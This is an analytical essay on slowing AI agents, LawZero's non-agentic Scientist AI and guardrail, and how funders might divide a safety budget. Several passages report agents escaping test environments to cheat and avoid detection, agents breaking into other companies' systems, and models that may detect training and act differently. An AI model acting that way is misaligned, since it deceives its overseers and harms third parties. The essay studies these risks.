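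On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

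The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In those terms, the signatories were asking for verification and perhaps a binding rule. The request is sensible, but it makes the letter weak evidence that employees can change what their companies do, since signing committed nobody to giving up revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording, so the letter may partly reflect what its leaders already thought.

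Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default ten days after the letter appeared. The two don't conflict, because the letter was about research and the default was about a product. But funders shouldn't assume that a company whose staff worry about the pace of AI will also keep its users in charge.

Companies sometimes stopped when they had a more immediate reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. Governments could also make companies stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials assessed the model's capabilities.

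Amodei proposed a more specific rule in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires this wait and outside testing, and lets the government block risky training. A legal wait would delay all the companies it covered, so none of them would fall behind another by obeying. It would also come closer than the letter to limiting autonomy, because it would temporarily keep the newest models from helping to build their successors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

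Voluntary agreements carry a legal risk that legislation avoids. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. An agreement to keep approval steps could attract a similar complaint, since it would stop companies from competing on something many customers want. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for companies to agree on a few narrow rules, such as always asking before an irreversible payment.

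Companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could provide some of the verification that the game requires, including checks on the agents that companies use internally, but a voluntary accord gives them little power to punish anyone. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so safety organisations have a few weeks to propose that auditors record which actions need a person's approval at each company and whether the company has relaxed those rules since the last audit.

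## Whether non-agentic AI can compete with agents

A company that keeps people in charge of its AI usually gives up some profit, so company norms are hard to sustain. Research could reduce the lost profit by improving less autonomous AI. With less profit at stake, strict liability could change developers' choices even if victims were compensated for only part of the harm.

A good substitute would also make strict laws more realistic, as substitutes did for the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose work helped create modern AI, makes this argument for his own research. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that governments would find AI much easier to regulate if developers had a demonstrably safe way to build competent systems.

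Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop a non-agentic system he calls Scientist AI. LawZero treats agency as a combination of the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence. It wants to make Scientist AI highly intelligent while limiting its actions and goals.

### How Scientist AI would learn from human writing

Developers first train today's language models to predict human text, then reward them for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive.

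Scientist AI would learn from roughly the same text, but a program would label it first. The program would turn most of the text into records that someone said something, with details such as the source and date. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website would become a record that the society had made the claim. The program would label as fact only things like direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical statements.

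The system would then look for the best explanation of all these records. The possible explanations for any claim must include that it is true, so the system has to estimate how likely that is. A component called the Explainer suggests other explanations, such as the speaker's motives, and the predictor gives each one a probability.

Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Before the announcement, the system gave the drug a 30% chance of working. It estimates a 95% chance that the company would make the announcement if the drug worked, and a 50% chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drug works is now (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 45%. If ten newspapers repeat the announcement without checking it, the figure should hardly change, because they would have repeated it whether or not the drug worked. A model that imitated the newspapers might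 learn to repeat the claim that the drug works.

The ideal answer to any question is the probability that Bayes' rule gives after accounting for all the training data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for most of human writing, so training only brings the predictor closer to it. Bengio and his co-authors call the predictor honest, meaning that its answers, even when wrong, depend on the evidence and not on what the answers might achieve.

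Users could ask about the world directly by writing their questions in the format used for facts. But most of the labelled facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, while many important questions are about people and politics. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, wondered whether the method would fail in those areas or make the system answer "I don't know" all the time. Bengio replied that if the system lacked good evidence, it should give probabilities far from 0% and 100%.

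That is a good answer for a safety system, but customers won't pay much for an adviser that is unsure about everything. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system can extend the format for facts to these areas, and they say experiments still have to test this.

### Training that ignores the effects of an answer

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to manipulate people if its developers rewarded it badly, for example whenever its published forecasts came true. Suppose a user asks such a system whether a bank will fail. If warnings cause panic, they might come true 95% of the time, while reassurances come true 90% of the time. Training would then favour warnings, even about healthy banks. Bengio gives the more extreme example of a system that kills everyone to make the world easier to predict.

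LawZero's solution is consequence invariance. Developers may score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, never on the effects of its answers. They also can't choose between versions of the predictor based on which made better forecasts after release.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. Suppose two futures are equally likely given the past, and two predictors are mirror images, with one's answers favouring the first future and the other's favouring the second. Training must treat both predictors the same way, but it can still teach a predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers.

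Some questions have more than one accurate answer because publishing an answer can affect what happens. A warning about a bank might prove accurate if the system publishes it, and so might a reassurance. In LawZero's design, a separate program chooses between such answers using rules that people can inspect, for example by picking the one less likely to cause harm.

Consequence invariance could put companies at a disadvantage. Developers couldn't train the predictor by reinforcement learning on real-world results, so they would give up a method behind much of the recent progress in coding. A company that released several predictors and kept the one customers liked best would arguably also break the condition, since it would be selecting a predictor for its answers' effect on customers. Competition could therefore bring back the incentives that LawZero is trying to remove, even if every training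 run met the condition.

### What the 2026 safety paper proves

The main theorem in the July 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the probability of a specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers.

The theorem starts from a large collection of untrained predictors with random settings, grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R* at every stage of training. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the upper bound is 100%, which provides no assurance of safety.

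The proof takes a few lines if *C* is assumed to have a limit, so the safety case depends mostly on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues think that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, and that *R* is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction.

They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be severely harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

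However, the errors could have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated emotional dependence as harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for that reason. If 1% of predictors made this mistake, the probability would be close to 1%. The paper says that its figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It also argues that training would penalise the mistake wherever the evidence showed it was wrong. But if the training data contained too little evidence about emotional dependence, even the ideal predictor might make the same mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes of that kind.

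Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Random predictors almost never score as well as trained ones, so researchers can't generate a sample and count the dangerous ones. Experiments could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but they couldn't prove that *R* is small.

The safety case also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail and that nobody has rigged the training data. It only partly addresses the possibility that a system knows things it can't or doesn't express in words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument is not an absolute guarantee and lists several risks the argument doesn't cover.

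| Risk outside the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A government uses accurate predictions to find dissidents |
| Honest mistakes | The guardrail misses a dangerous drug interaction because it isn't in the data |
| Agents built on the predictor | A program keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out |

The paper also leaves out predictors that interact with each other and users who design questions to trick the system. These limits are reasonable for a first theoretical paper, and developers can still use the result to identify training methods to avoid. But a funder shouldn't treat the result as evidence that a commercial product would be safe, especially since most companies want agents.

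### A guardrail that makes agents easier to use

The nonprofit LawZero intends its first product to work alongside agents. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The guardrail would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

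In the July paper, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. Suppose it blocks anything that would at least triple the odds. It would still approve ten actions in a row that each double the odds, even though together they would raise the chance of harm from one in 100,000 to about 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers need a separate way to limit total risk, such as a risk budget that each action uses up.

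The agents' behaviour in 2026 has increased demand for guardrails. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. He sees problems with both common kinds of monitor. A small model may not be clever enough to catch a capable agent, while a large model trained in the usual way may itself be dishonest.

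It is unclear how capable LawZero's guardrail would have to be. When LawZero launched, Bengio said a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By April 2026, he thought it would need less computing power than the agent because it would specialise in predicting harm. Both could be true, but he also warned that an agent trained separately might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

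A successful guardrail would probably lead companies to use more agents. Suppose an agent would save a bank $2 on each payment, but one payment in 1,000 would go wrong and cost the bank $5,000. The expected loss is $5 per payment, so the bank leaves its staff in charge. If a guardrail stopped 80% of the bad payments, the expected loss would fall to $1 and the bank would switch to the agent. The bank would be better off, and its customers might be too, but people would make fewer of the bank's decisions.

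Bengio expects early demand for non-agentic AI to come from fields such as banking and the military, where businesses are wary of unreliable agents. OpenAI and Anthropic already let automated checks replace many human approvals for coding agents. A more honest check would strengthen the case for replacing human approvals in other fields.

Bengio replies that guardrails reduce the risk from agents companies already use, which gives researchers more time to develop something better. This is a good reason to fund guardrails. But a funder who wants people to keep making consequential decisions should count them as work that makes agents safer, and expect them to make agents somewhat more common.

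### Bengio's plan to build agents

LawZero ultimately wants to build agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals, when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents". This is partly a change of emphasis, because he had already suggested in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that non-agentic AI could be a first step towards safe agents.

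In the basic method, a program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The program then carries out the most promising action that is safe enough. If one action has a 90% chance of success and a 3% chance of harm, and another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm, a program with a 1% limit on harm would choose the second.

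This closely resembles Karnofsky's comparison of tools and agents. The predictor does the calculation, and a short program determines whether a person sees the result or a machine acts on it.

However, an agent that searches through many actions is likely to find some harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail approves one in 1,000 harmful actions and the agent considers 5,000 of them, about five will get through. The agent may choose one of these if it looks like the best way to achieve the goal. Bengio proposes reducing this problem by training a single network to choose actions and predict harm. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, and training would avoid pushing the agent towards actions whose harm estimates were unreliable.

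Bengio believes he can extend the mathematical guarantees to such an agent, but the July paper doesn't do so. LawZero describes agents as current research, and Bengio expects the agentic version to take "more years than months".

With this plan, he accepts much of the market argument, since he no longer expects a predictor to satisfy most buyers. But he rejects the idea that developers must train useful agents by rewarding results in the world. If he is right, companies could sell agents without the hidden goals that worry him most, which would greatly improve safety.

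A successful honest predictor would do more to make agents safer than to keep AI a service, because an agent built on it could still run a business without asking anyone.

The design could still help services, because a company could use the same predictor in a tool that only recommends actions and in an agent that carries them out. The tool would then be just as good at choosing actions, and the agent's main advantage would be that it didn't have to wait for a person. Buyers might accept the wait for decisions that are rare or expensive.

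### Doubts about whether a predictor could keep up

A predictor that gives good answers could still be less useful than an agent. One reader of Wiblin's summary of the interview imagined two armies with superintelligent AI. One army's AI tells soldiers where to aim, while the other's fires its own gun. The reader expected the second army to have the advantage, and thought a firm run entirely by AI would beat one that only took advice from it.

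LawZero can reply that agents built on Scientist AI would also act directly. The reader knew of that plan but didn't see how such an agent could perform as well without reinforcement learning. Wiblin raised the related problem that AI models a year or two earlier had known a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and had needed a lot of extra training to become good at practical tasks.

Bengio thinks a predictor could learn these skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. AlphaGo's history suggests that such a predictor might match those agents but struggle to surpass them, since the program had to play against itself to surpass the people it had learned from.

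Getting new information is a smaller problem for non-agentic AI. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, so a separate program could use the predictor to choose useful experiments and check that they were safe. Bengio and colleagues would also let such a program search databases or run simulations. The results could help the predictor answer the current question, and developers could add them to the data for a later training run.

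Bengio goes further and expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size. It would have to break its reasoning into claims it could check against one another, and it would learn about causes, which should help it in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical because AI companies would presumably have invested more in the approach if it had such an advantage.

Bengio answered that the companies didn't yet understand his work, because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition left them little attention for anything new. The mathematics has been public since July, so his first reason is weaker now. But a company still wouldn't learn much about performance from the paper. Its claims about accuracy apply given enough data and computing power, and don't show how Scientist AI would compare with an ordinary model on a fixed budget.

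Even a competitive Scientist AI might not prevent others from building something more dangerous. Another reader of Wiblin's summary thought the approach would be much more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI, because without a ban, some people would ask the system how to build a superintelligence and others would race to build one first.

The reader who had compared the two armies replied that people could ask the system whether their safety plan would fail, and might stop if it gave an 88.5% chance of disaster. The other reader agreed that careful people would ask, but thought that many others never would. This seems right. An honest forecast can help people coordinate, but a company that fears its rivals may still take a risk it fully understands.

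Bengio agrees that research isn't enough. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he thinks even a safe method needs strong governance because people could misuse it. He wants a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

### $35 million against billions

By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio was negotiating with several governments and expected the total to reach hundreds of millions soon, but he thought training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions. The leading AI companies together spend hundreds of billions.

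LawZero doesn't plan to match that spending. It wants to show the method works on a small scale, then persuade companies, governments or large donors to pay for the rest. Bengio thinks a full-scale version wouldn't cost much more to train than an ordinary model, because it could use the same kinds of networks and most of the same techniques. But a company that trained both its usual agent and an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor it would need roughly twice as much computing power.

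LawZero can also save money by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training with the new data format and objective. But Bengio said that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, which LawZero cannot afford without outside funding. He thinks the fine-tuned model would probably be safe enough to be useful as a guardrail.

Companies may also be unwilling to give the project attention. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company could fall behind if it moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI and the idea failed. A company already losing might be more interested, because it has less to lose and could overtake its rivals if the idea worked. Governments such as those of Canada, the UK and Australia might support it for the same reason, since they can't easily compete with the largest American companies.

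Critics also worry that the research will take too long. If the first products arrive in 2027 and the agentic version takes several more years, ordinary agents may be far more capable and more entrenched by then. Bengio plans to release something useful at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. This makes the research more likely to be of some use, but the early stages help companies use agents, and a competitive alternative to today's agents comes last.

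### What a fair test would measure

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. One is to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to fine-tune larger existing models and see whether they become less deceptive without losing ability as training continues.

LawZero's early work has shown that the second kind of test could be misleading. Bengio said that most of the openly available models LawZero tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely on those tests. A fall in scores might therefore have nothing to do with Scientist AI. Researchers could check by fine-tuning an identical copy of the model on ordinary text for the same length of time and comparing the two.

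LawZero has also published an experiment on existing models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use similar disturbances during training, a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently. The experiment supports Bengio's concern about ordinary models but doesn't test his alternative.

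A fair comparison would give both approaches the same total computing power for training, including whatever LawZero uses to label its data and whatever the other developer uses for reinforcement learning. Leaving out reinforcement learning would make Scientist AI look better than it is, because customers would compare it with models that have had that training.

| Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
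| Accuracy | Ask both systems for probabilities on questions whose answers nobody knew when training ended |
| Cost | Add up the computing power and human time that each finished job requires |
| Usefulness | Give both systems the same real jobs and count how many they complete well |
| Honesty | Reward each system's user for a false answer and see whether the system supplies one |

Researchers could measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. A system that assigns every statement a 50% probability scores 0.25, so comparing Scientist AI's score with 0.25 would show whether it was well informed or merely cautious.

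The cost of answering questions matters as well as the cost of training. Scientist AI can answer immediately or consider several explanations and average the results. If it needed to weigh 20 explanations to match an ordinary model's accuracy, each answer might cost about 20 times as much as an immediate one. That could be acceptable for a medical diagnosis but not for sorting email.

To measure how useful Scientist AI's predictor is, researchers should test it both as a tool for people and as part of an agent. If people using the tool did nearly as well as an ordinary agent, the research would have made less agentic AI more competitive. If the predictor did well only as part of an agent, Scientist AI would support the case for safer agents more than the case for AI remaining a service.

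A guardrail needs its own test because false alarms could make it too annoying to use. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would stop 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. Users might then switch it off, in the same way that many users of coding agents stopped reading approval requests.

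Researchers should repeat all these tests at several model sizes, since a small model may not predict how a large one will behave. Suppose Scientist AI completes 20% fewer tasks than an ordinary model at 1 billion parameters, 12% fewer at 3 billion and 7% fewer at 10 billion. Companies and governments would then have a reason to pay for a larger version. If the gap grew instead, funders would learn that the method was falling behind before anyone had spent billions on it.

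## How influence over the outcome changes the division of a safety budget

Funders have to divide their money before they know how well liability law, limits on autonomy, company norms or non-agentic designs can keep AI a service. They can still calculate how effective work on these measures would have to be to justify part of the budget, and how its success would change the value of everything else they fund.

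### The best split when funders can't change the outcome

Suppose an agentic world has probability *p* whatever funders do. They spend a share *a* of the budget on agent-world safety, such as ways to monitor unsupervised agents, and a share *s* on services-world safety, such as preventing the misuse of AI services. *VA* is the chance of a good outcome, meaning no catastrophe, in an agentic world, and it rises with *a*. *VS* is the same chance in a services world, and it rises with *s*. The overall chance of a good outcome is

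*p* × *VA*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × *VS*(*s*)

Funders have found the best split when moving a dollar from one kind of work to the other would no longer help. If *VA*′ and *VS*′ are the gains in each world from spending slightly more there, the best split satisfies

*p* × *VA*′(*a*) = (1 − *p*) × *VS*′(*s*)

For example, let *p* be 0.8, *VA* be 0.4 + 0.2√*a* and *VS* be 0.8 + 0.2√*s*. Without any safety spending, the chance of a good outcome is 40% in an agentic world and 80% in a services world. Spending the whole budget on either world would raise the chance of a good outcome there by 20 percentage points, and spending a quarter of it would raise the chance by 10. These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them, so the results are useful mainly for showing which inputs matter.

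Here *VA*′ is 0.1/√*a* and *VS*′ is 0.1/√*s*, so the condition becomes √*a* = 4√*s*, or *a* = 16*s*. Funders should therefore spend about 94% of the budget on agent-world safety and 6% on services-world safety, even though an agentic world is only four times as likely as a services world.

The best split gives a 64.5% chance of a good outcome, compared with 64.0% for spending everything on agents and 62.1% for an equal split. The example therefore supports Richard Ngo's advice to concentrate on agents, except that a few percent of the budget is better spent on the services world, where it pays for the easiest improvements.

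A funder who supplies only a small part of the community's money should compare these shares with everyone's combined spending. If other funders had left services-world safety with 2% of the total, a small funder could spend its whole budget there and still leave it below 6%.

### How effective steering has to be

Now suppose funders can also spend a share *x* on steering, so that *a* + *s* + *x* = 1, and that *p* falls as *x* rises. Each point of probability that moves from the agentic world to the services world improves the overall chance of a good outcome by *VS* − *VA* of a point. If *p*′ is the change in *p* from slightly more steering, which is negative, the best division satisfies

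−*p*′(*x*) × (*VS* − *VA*) = *p* × *VA*′(*a*) = (1 − *p*) × *VS*′(*s*)

If the left side is smaller than the others when *x* is zero, a little steering isn't worth its cost.

In the example, the 94-to-6 split gives about a 59% chance of a good outcome in an agentic world and 85% in a services world, a gap of 25.4 points before rounding. Spending another 1% of the budget on safety in either world would raise the overall chance by about 0.082 points. To match that, 1% spent on steering must cut *p*, the chance of an agentic world, by at least 0.082/0.254, or about 0.32 points.

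A funder can use this threshold to judge a particular grant. Suppose a funder with $100 million is considering giving $1 million to a campaign for a new liability law. If the grant has a 5% chance of deciding whether the law passes, the law would have to cut the probability of an agentic world by about 6.5 percentage points to meet the threshold. If the grant has only a 1% chance of being decisive, the law would have to cut it by about 32 points, and it is hard to believe any single law could do that.

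### If agents are not the worse world

The threshold depends heavily on how much more dangerous an agentic world is. The table shows the threshold for different chances of a good outcome in an agentic world without safety spending, with everything else kept the same.

| Chance in an agentic world without safety spending | Advantage of a services world after safety spending | Cut in *p* needed from the first 1% spent on steering |
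|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 points | 0.32 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 0.53 points |
| 60% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 70% | −5 points | None, because steering would do harm |

At 60%, a world with agents is still worse than one with services, but steering has to be almost five times as effective as at 40%. At 70%, agents start out more dangerous than services, but 94% of safety spending goes to agents, which makes them the safer of the two. Steering towards services would then lower the chance of a good outcome, and funders would gain by making agents more common if 1% of the budget could raise *p* by about 1.8 points.

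Whether a world of AI agents is more dangerous than a world of AI services depends partly on which catastrophe is most likely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) distinguishes the danger of people misusing AI, for example to invent a deadlier virus, from the more speculative danger of a superintelligent AI itself. A terrorist could get a lot of help from a very capable service that only answers questions. If misuse is the main danger, the two worlds may be about equally risky, and steering toward services is worth little. If the main danger is AI that escapes human control, agents could be much riskier.

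Some estimates of risk differ between situations by much more than the gap in the example. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under different amounts of political will to prevent one. The estimate is 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. These scenarios differ in political will, not in whether AI is a service or an agent. But if the two worlds in the example were also 68 points apart, 1% of the budget would only have to cut *p* by about 0.12 points.

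Even so, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on two scenarios in between. In one, a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In the other, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. This is consistent with the threshold, because a large gap makes steering worthwhile only if funders can change which scenario happens. Greenblatt does favour building political will where there is almost none. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt has since joined the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* to set out a path, also called Plan A, by which the world could reach a better future.

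### Reducing a loss or its probability

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They called reducing the size of a possible loss "self-insurance" and reducing its probability "self-protection". Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, *Prevention and precaution*, gives sprinklers as an example of self-insurance, because they limit the damage from a fire. Stronger locks are self-protection, because they make a burglary less likely. Good brakes are both, because they prevent some car accidents and make others less severe.

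If the agent world is the worse one, agent-world safety is a kind of self-insurance and steering is a kind of self-protection. The conditions for the best amounts of steering and self-protection are also similar. The benefit of self-protection is the fall in the probability of a loss multiplied by the difference in a person's welfare with and without the loss, and the benefit of steering is the fall in *p* multiplied by *VS* − *VA*.

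Ehrlich and Becker asked how ordinary insurance affects these choices. A household with insurance loses less in a fire, so it gains less from preventing one. But if the insurer charges less when the household takes precautions, insurance can encourage prevention. People who buy insurance may therefore spend either more or less on self-protection.

Agent-world safety work discourages steering in the same way, because it narrows the gap between the worlds. But funders may get something like an insurer's discount for steering if it also gives safety researchers more time. Suppose a law cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.7 and also delays the use of agents in power grids and banks. The lower probability reduces the value of agent-world research by an eighth. If the delay makes that research more than about 14% more productive, its value still rises, since 0.7 × 1.14 is about 0.8.

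Courbage and colleagues also report that more risk-averse people invest more in self-insurance, at least when it works reliably, but may invest less in prevention, or self-protection. Someone who buys a better lock and is burgled anyway has lost both the belongings and the price of the lock. Funders who try to keep AI a service and fail are in a similar position, because they have spent less on making an agentic world safe.

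When the only possible results are a good outcome and a catastrophe, even a very cautious funder should choose whatever makes the good outcome most likely, so caution alone is not a reason to avoid steering. Caution would matter if funders also cared about degrees of harm, for example because some failures in an agentic world would be much worse than others.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two activities substitutes if doing more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In the model, steering is a substitute for agent-world work and a complement to services-world work.

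This follows from the value of spending slightly more on each world. For agents, that value is *p* × *VA*′(*a*). As steering increases, it changes at the rate *p*′(*x*) × *VA*′(*a*), which is negative because *p*′ is negative. For services, the value is (1 − *p*) × *VS*′(*s*), and it changes at the rate −*p*′(*x*) × *VS*′(*s*), which is positive.

Suppose steering cuts the probability of an agentic world from 80% to 70%, which raises the probability of a services world from 20% to 30%. The expected value of each dollar spent on agent-world safety then falls by an eighth, while that of each dollar spent on services-world safety rises by half. The best division of the money left after steering changes from 94% for agent-world safety and 6% for services-world safety to about 84% and 16%.

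Progress in safety research also changes the value of steering. If researchers found a cheap way to make a good outcome ten points more likely in an agentic world, the steering threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.53 points. The same improvement in a services world would lower it to 0.23 points. So the more funders expect research on agents to go well, the less interested they should be in steering.

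Steering AI toward services and working on agent-world safety are substitutes, but funders who steer still need agent-world safety in case steering fails. They should not spend the rest of their budget on it alone, because successful steering makes it more likely that the world will need services-world safety, which may have few researchers.

### Why a small change in leverage can move most of the budget

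The best size for the steering programme depends on whether steering becomes less effective as spending on it grows. The simplest assumption is that it doesn't, which gives *p* = 0.8 − *kx*, where *k* measures leverage. If *k* is 0.30, each 1% of the budget spent on steering cuts *p* by 0.30 percentage points, however much funders have already spent. The table shows the best division of the budget in the original example for several values of *k*.

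| Leverage, *k* | Steering | Agent-world safety | Services-world safety | Resulting *p* | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 80% | 64.5% |
| 0.32 | 62% | 26% | 12% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 0.35 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 55% | 65.6% |
| 0.40 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 48% | 67.1% |

Raising leverage from 0.30 to 0.35 raises the best share for steering from zero to about 72%. Almost all of this money comes from agent-world safety. The share for services-world safety grows, even though much less money is left after steering, because services-world safety complements steering.

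The jump comes from assuming that steering has a linear effect. Once funders start steering on a large scale, *p* falls and agent-world safety becomes less useful, so they lose less by taking more money from it. Taking that money also makes an agentic world more dangerous, and so more valuable to avoid. With *k* at 0.35, the gap between the worlds grows from about 25 points to 39. Both effects favour more steering, and under the linear assumption each extra dollar of steering lowers *p* by the same amount. Spending on steering stops growing only when so little money is left for safety that each remaining dollar there becomes very valuable.

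The same difficulty appears in research on self-protection. Courbage and colleagues note that there may not be a single best amount of prevention, even under the usual assumptions that it gets less effective and costs more as people do more of it. Economists often add further assumptions to rule the problem out. Funders can't rule it out so easily, because they might find an amount of spending on steering that is better than slightly more or less but worse than a very different amount.

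The leverage threshold is a test of this limited kind, because it shows only whether the first 1% spent on steering is worthwhile. With constant leverage, the best steering share actually jumps from zero to about half when *k* is about 0.303. In the version of the example where *VA* starts at 60%, a programme that took about three-quarters of the budget could be worthwhile with leverage of 0.61, although the first 1% would need 1.5. But it would have to cut *p* from 80% to about 35% without steering getting harder. For programmes of a realistic size, the thresholds of 0.32 and 1.5 are better guides.

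The gap between small and large programmes matters because the safety community has no shared budget. If *k* were 0.32, steering would not quite be worth the money for a small funder acting alone, but the whole community could raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 points by steering together. Courbage and colleagues describe a different coordination problem, in which people invest too little in self-protection because some of the benefit goes to others. Philanthropic funders should count that benefit, but an AI company may not, since its rivals would share the gains from any steering it paid for.

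A funder who chose wrongly near the jump would lose little. With *k* at 0.30, spending 45% of the budget on steering would lower the chance of a good outcome by only about 0.05 points compared with spending nothing on it. In this example, people who estimate leverage at 0.30 and people who estimate it at 0.35 therefore have no reason to argue bitterly, even though the model would give them very different budgets.

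### Diminishing returns and a mixed portfolio

Steering probably gets harder as funders spend more. They can start with the cheapest opportunities, such as supplying evidence for technical standards that officials are already writing. Later they have to pay for more expensive work, such as national campaigns against well-funded opponents.

Suppose *p* = 0.8 − 0.2√*x*. Spending the first 1% of the budget on steering cuts *p* by two points, but spending the entire budget on it would cut *p* by only 20. The best division is then about 12% for steering, 77% for agent-world safety and 11% for services-world safety. This lowers *p* to about 73% and raises the chance of a good outcome to 65.4%. If every 1% spent on steering instead cut *p* by 0.2 points, the total effect would still be 20 points, but steering's best share would be zero because the early spending would achieve much less.

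The steering share now changes smoothly. If the 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.1, the best share is about 3%, and if it becomes 0.3, about 33%. Funders still need to estimate leverage, but a small error no longer moves most of the budget.

A drawback of the square root is that it makes the first dollar of steering extremely effective, so the best share is never zero. For spending on AI risk, Jones uses a more cautious curve, in which the first dollar has a limited effect and some of the risk remains however much is spent. A similar curve for steering might be *p* = 0.8 − 0.1(1 − *e*^(−10*x*)). Steering could then cut *p* by at most ten points, and the first 1% of the budget would cut it by nearly one point. The best share would again be between 12% and 13%. But if the first 1% cut *p* by only 0.3 points, the best share would be zero.

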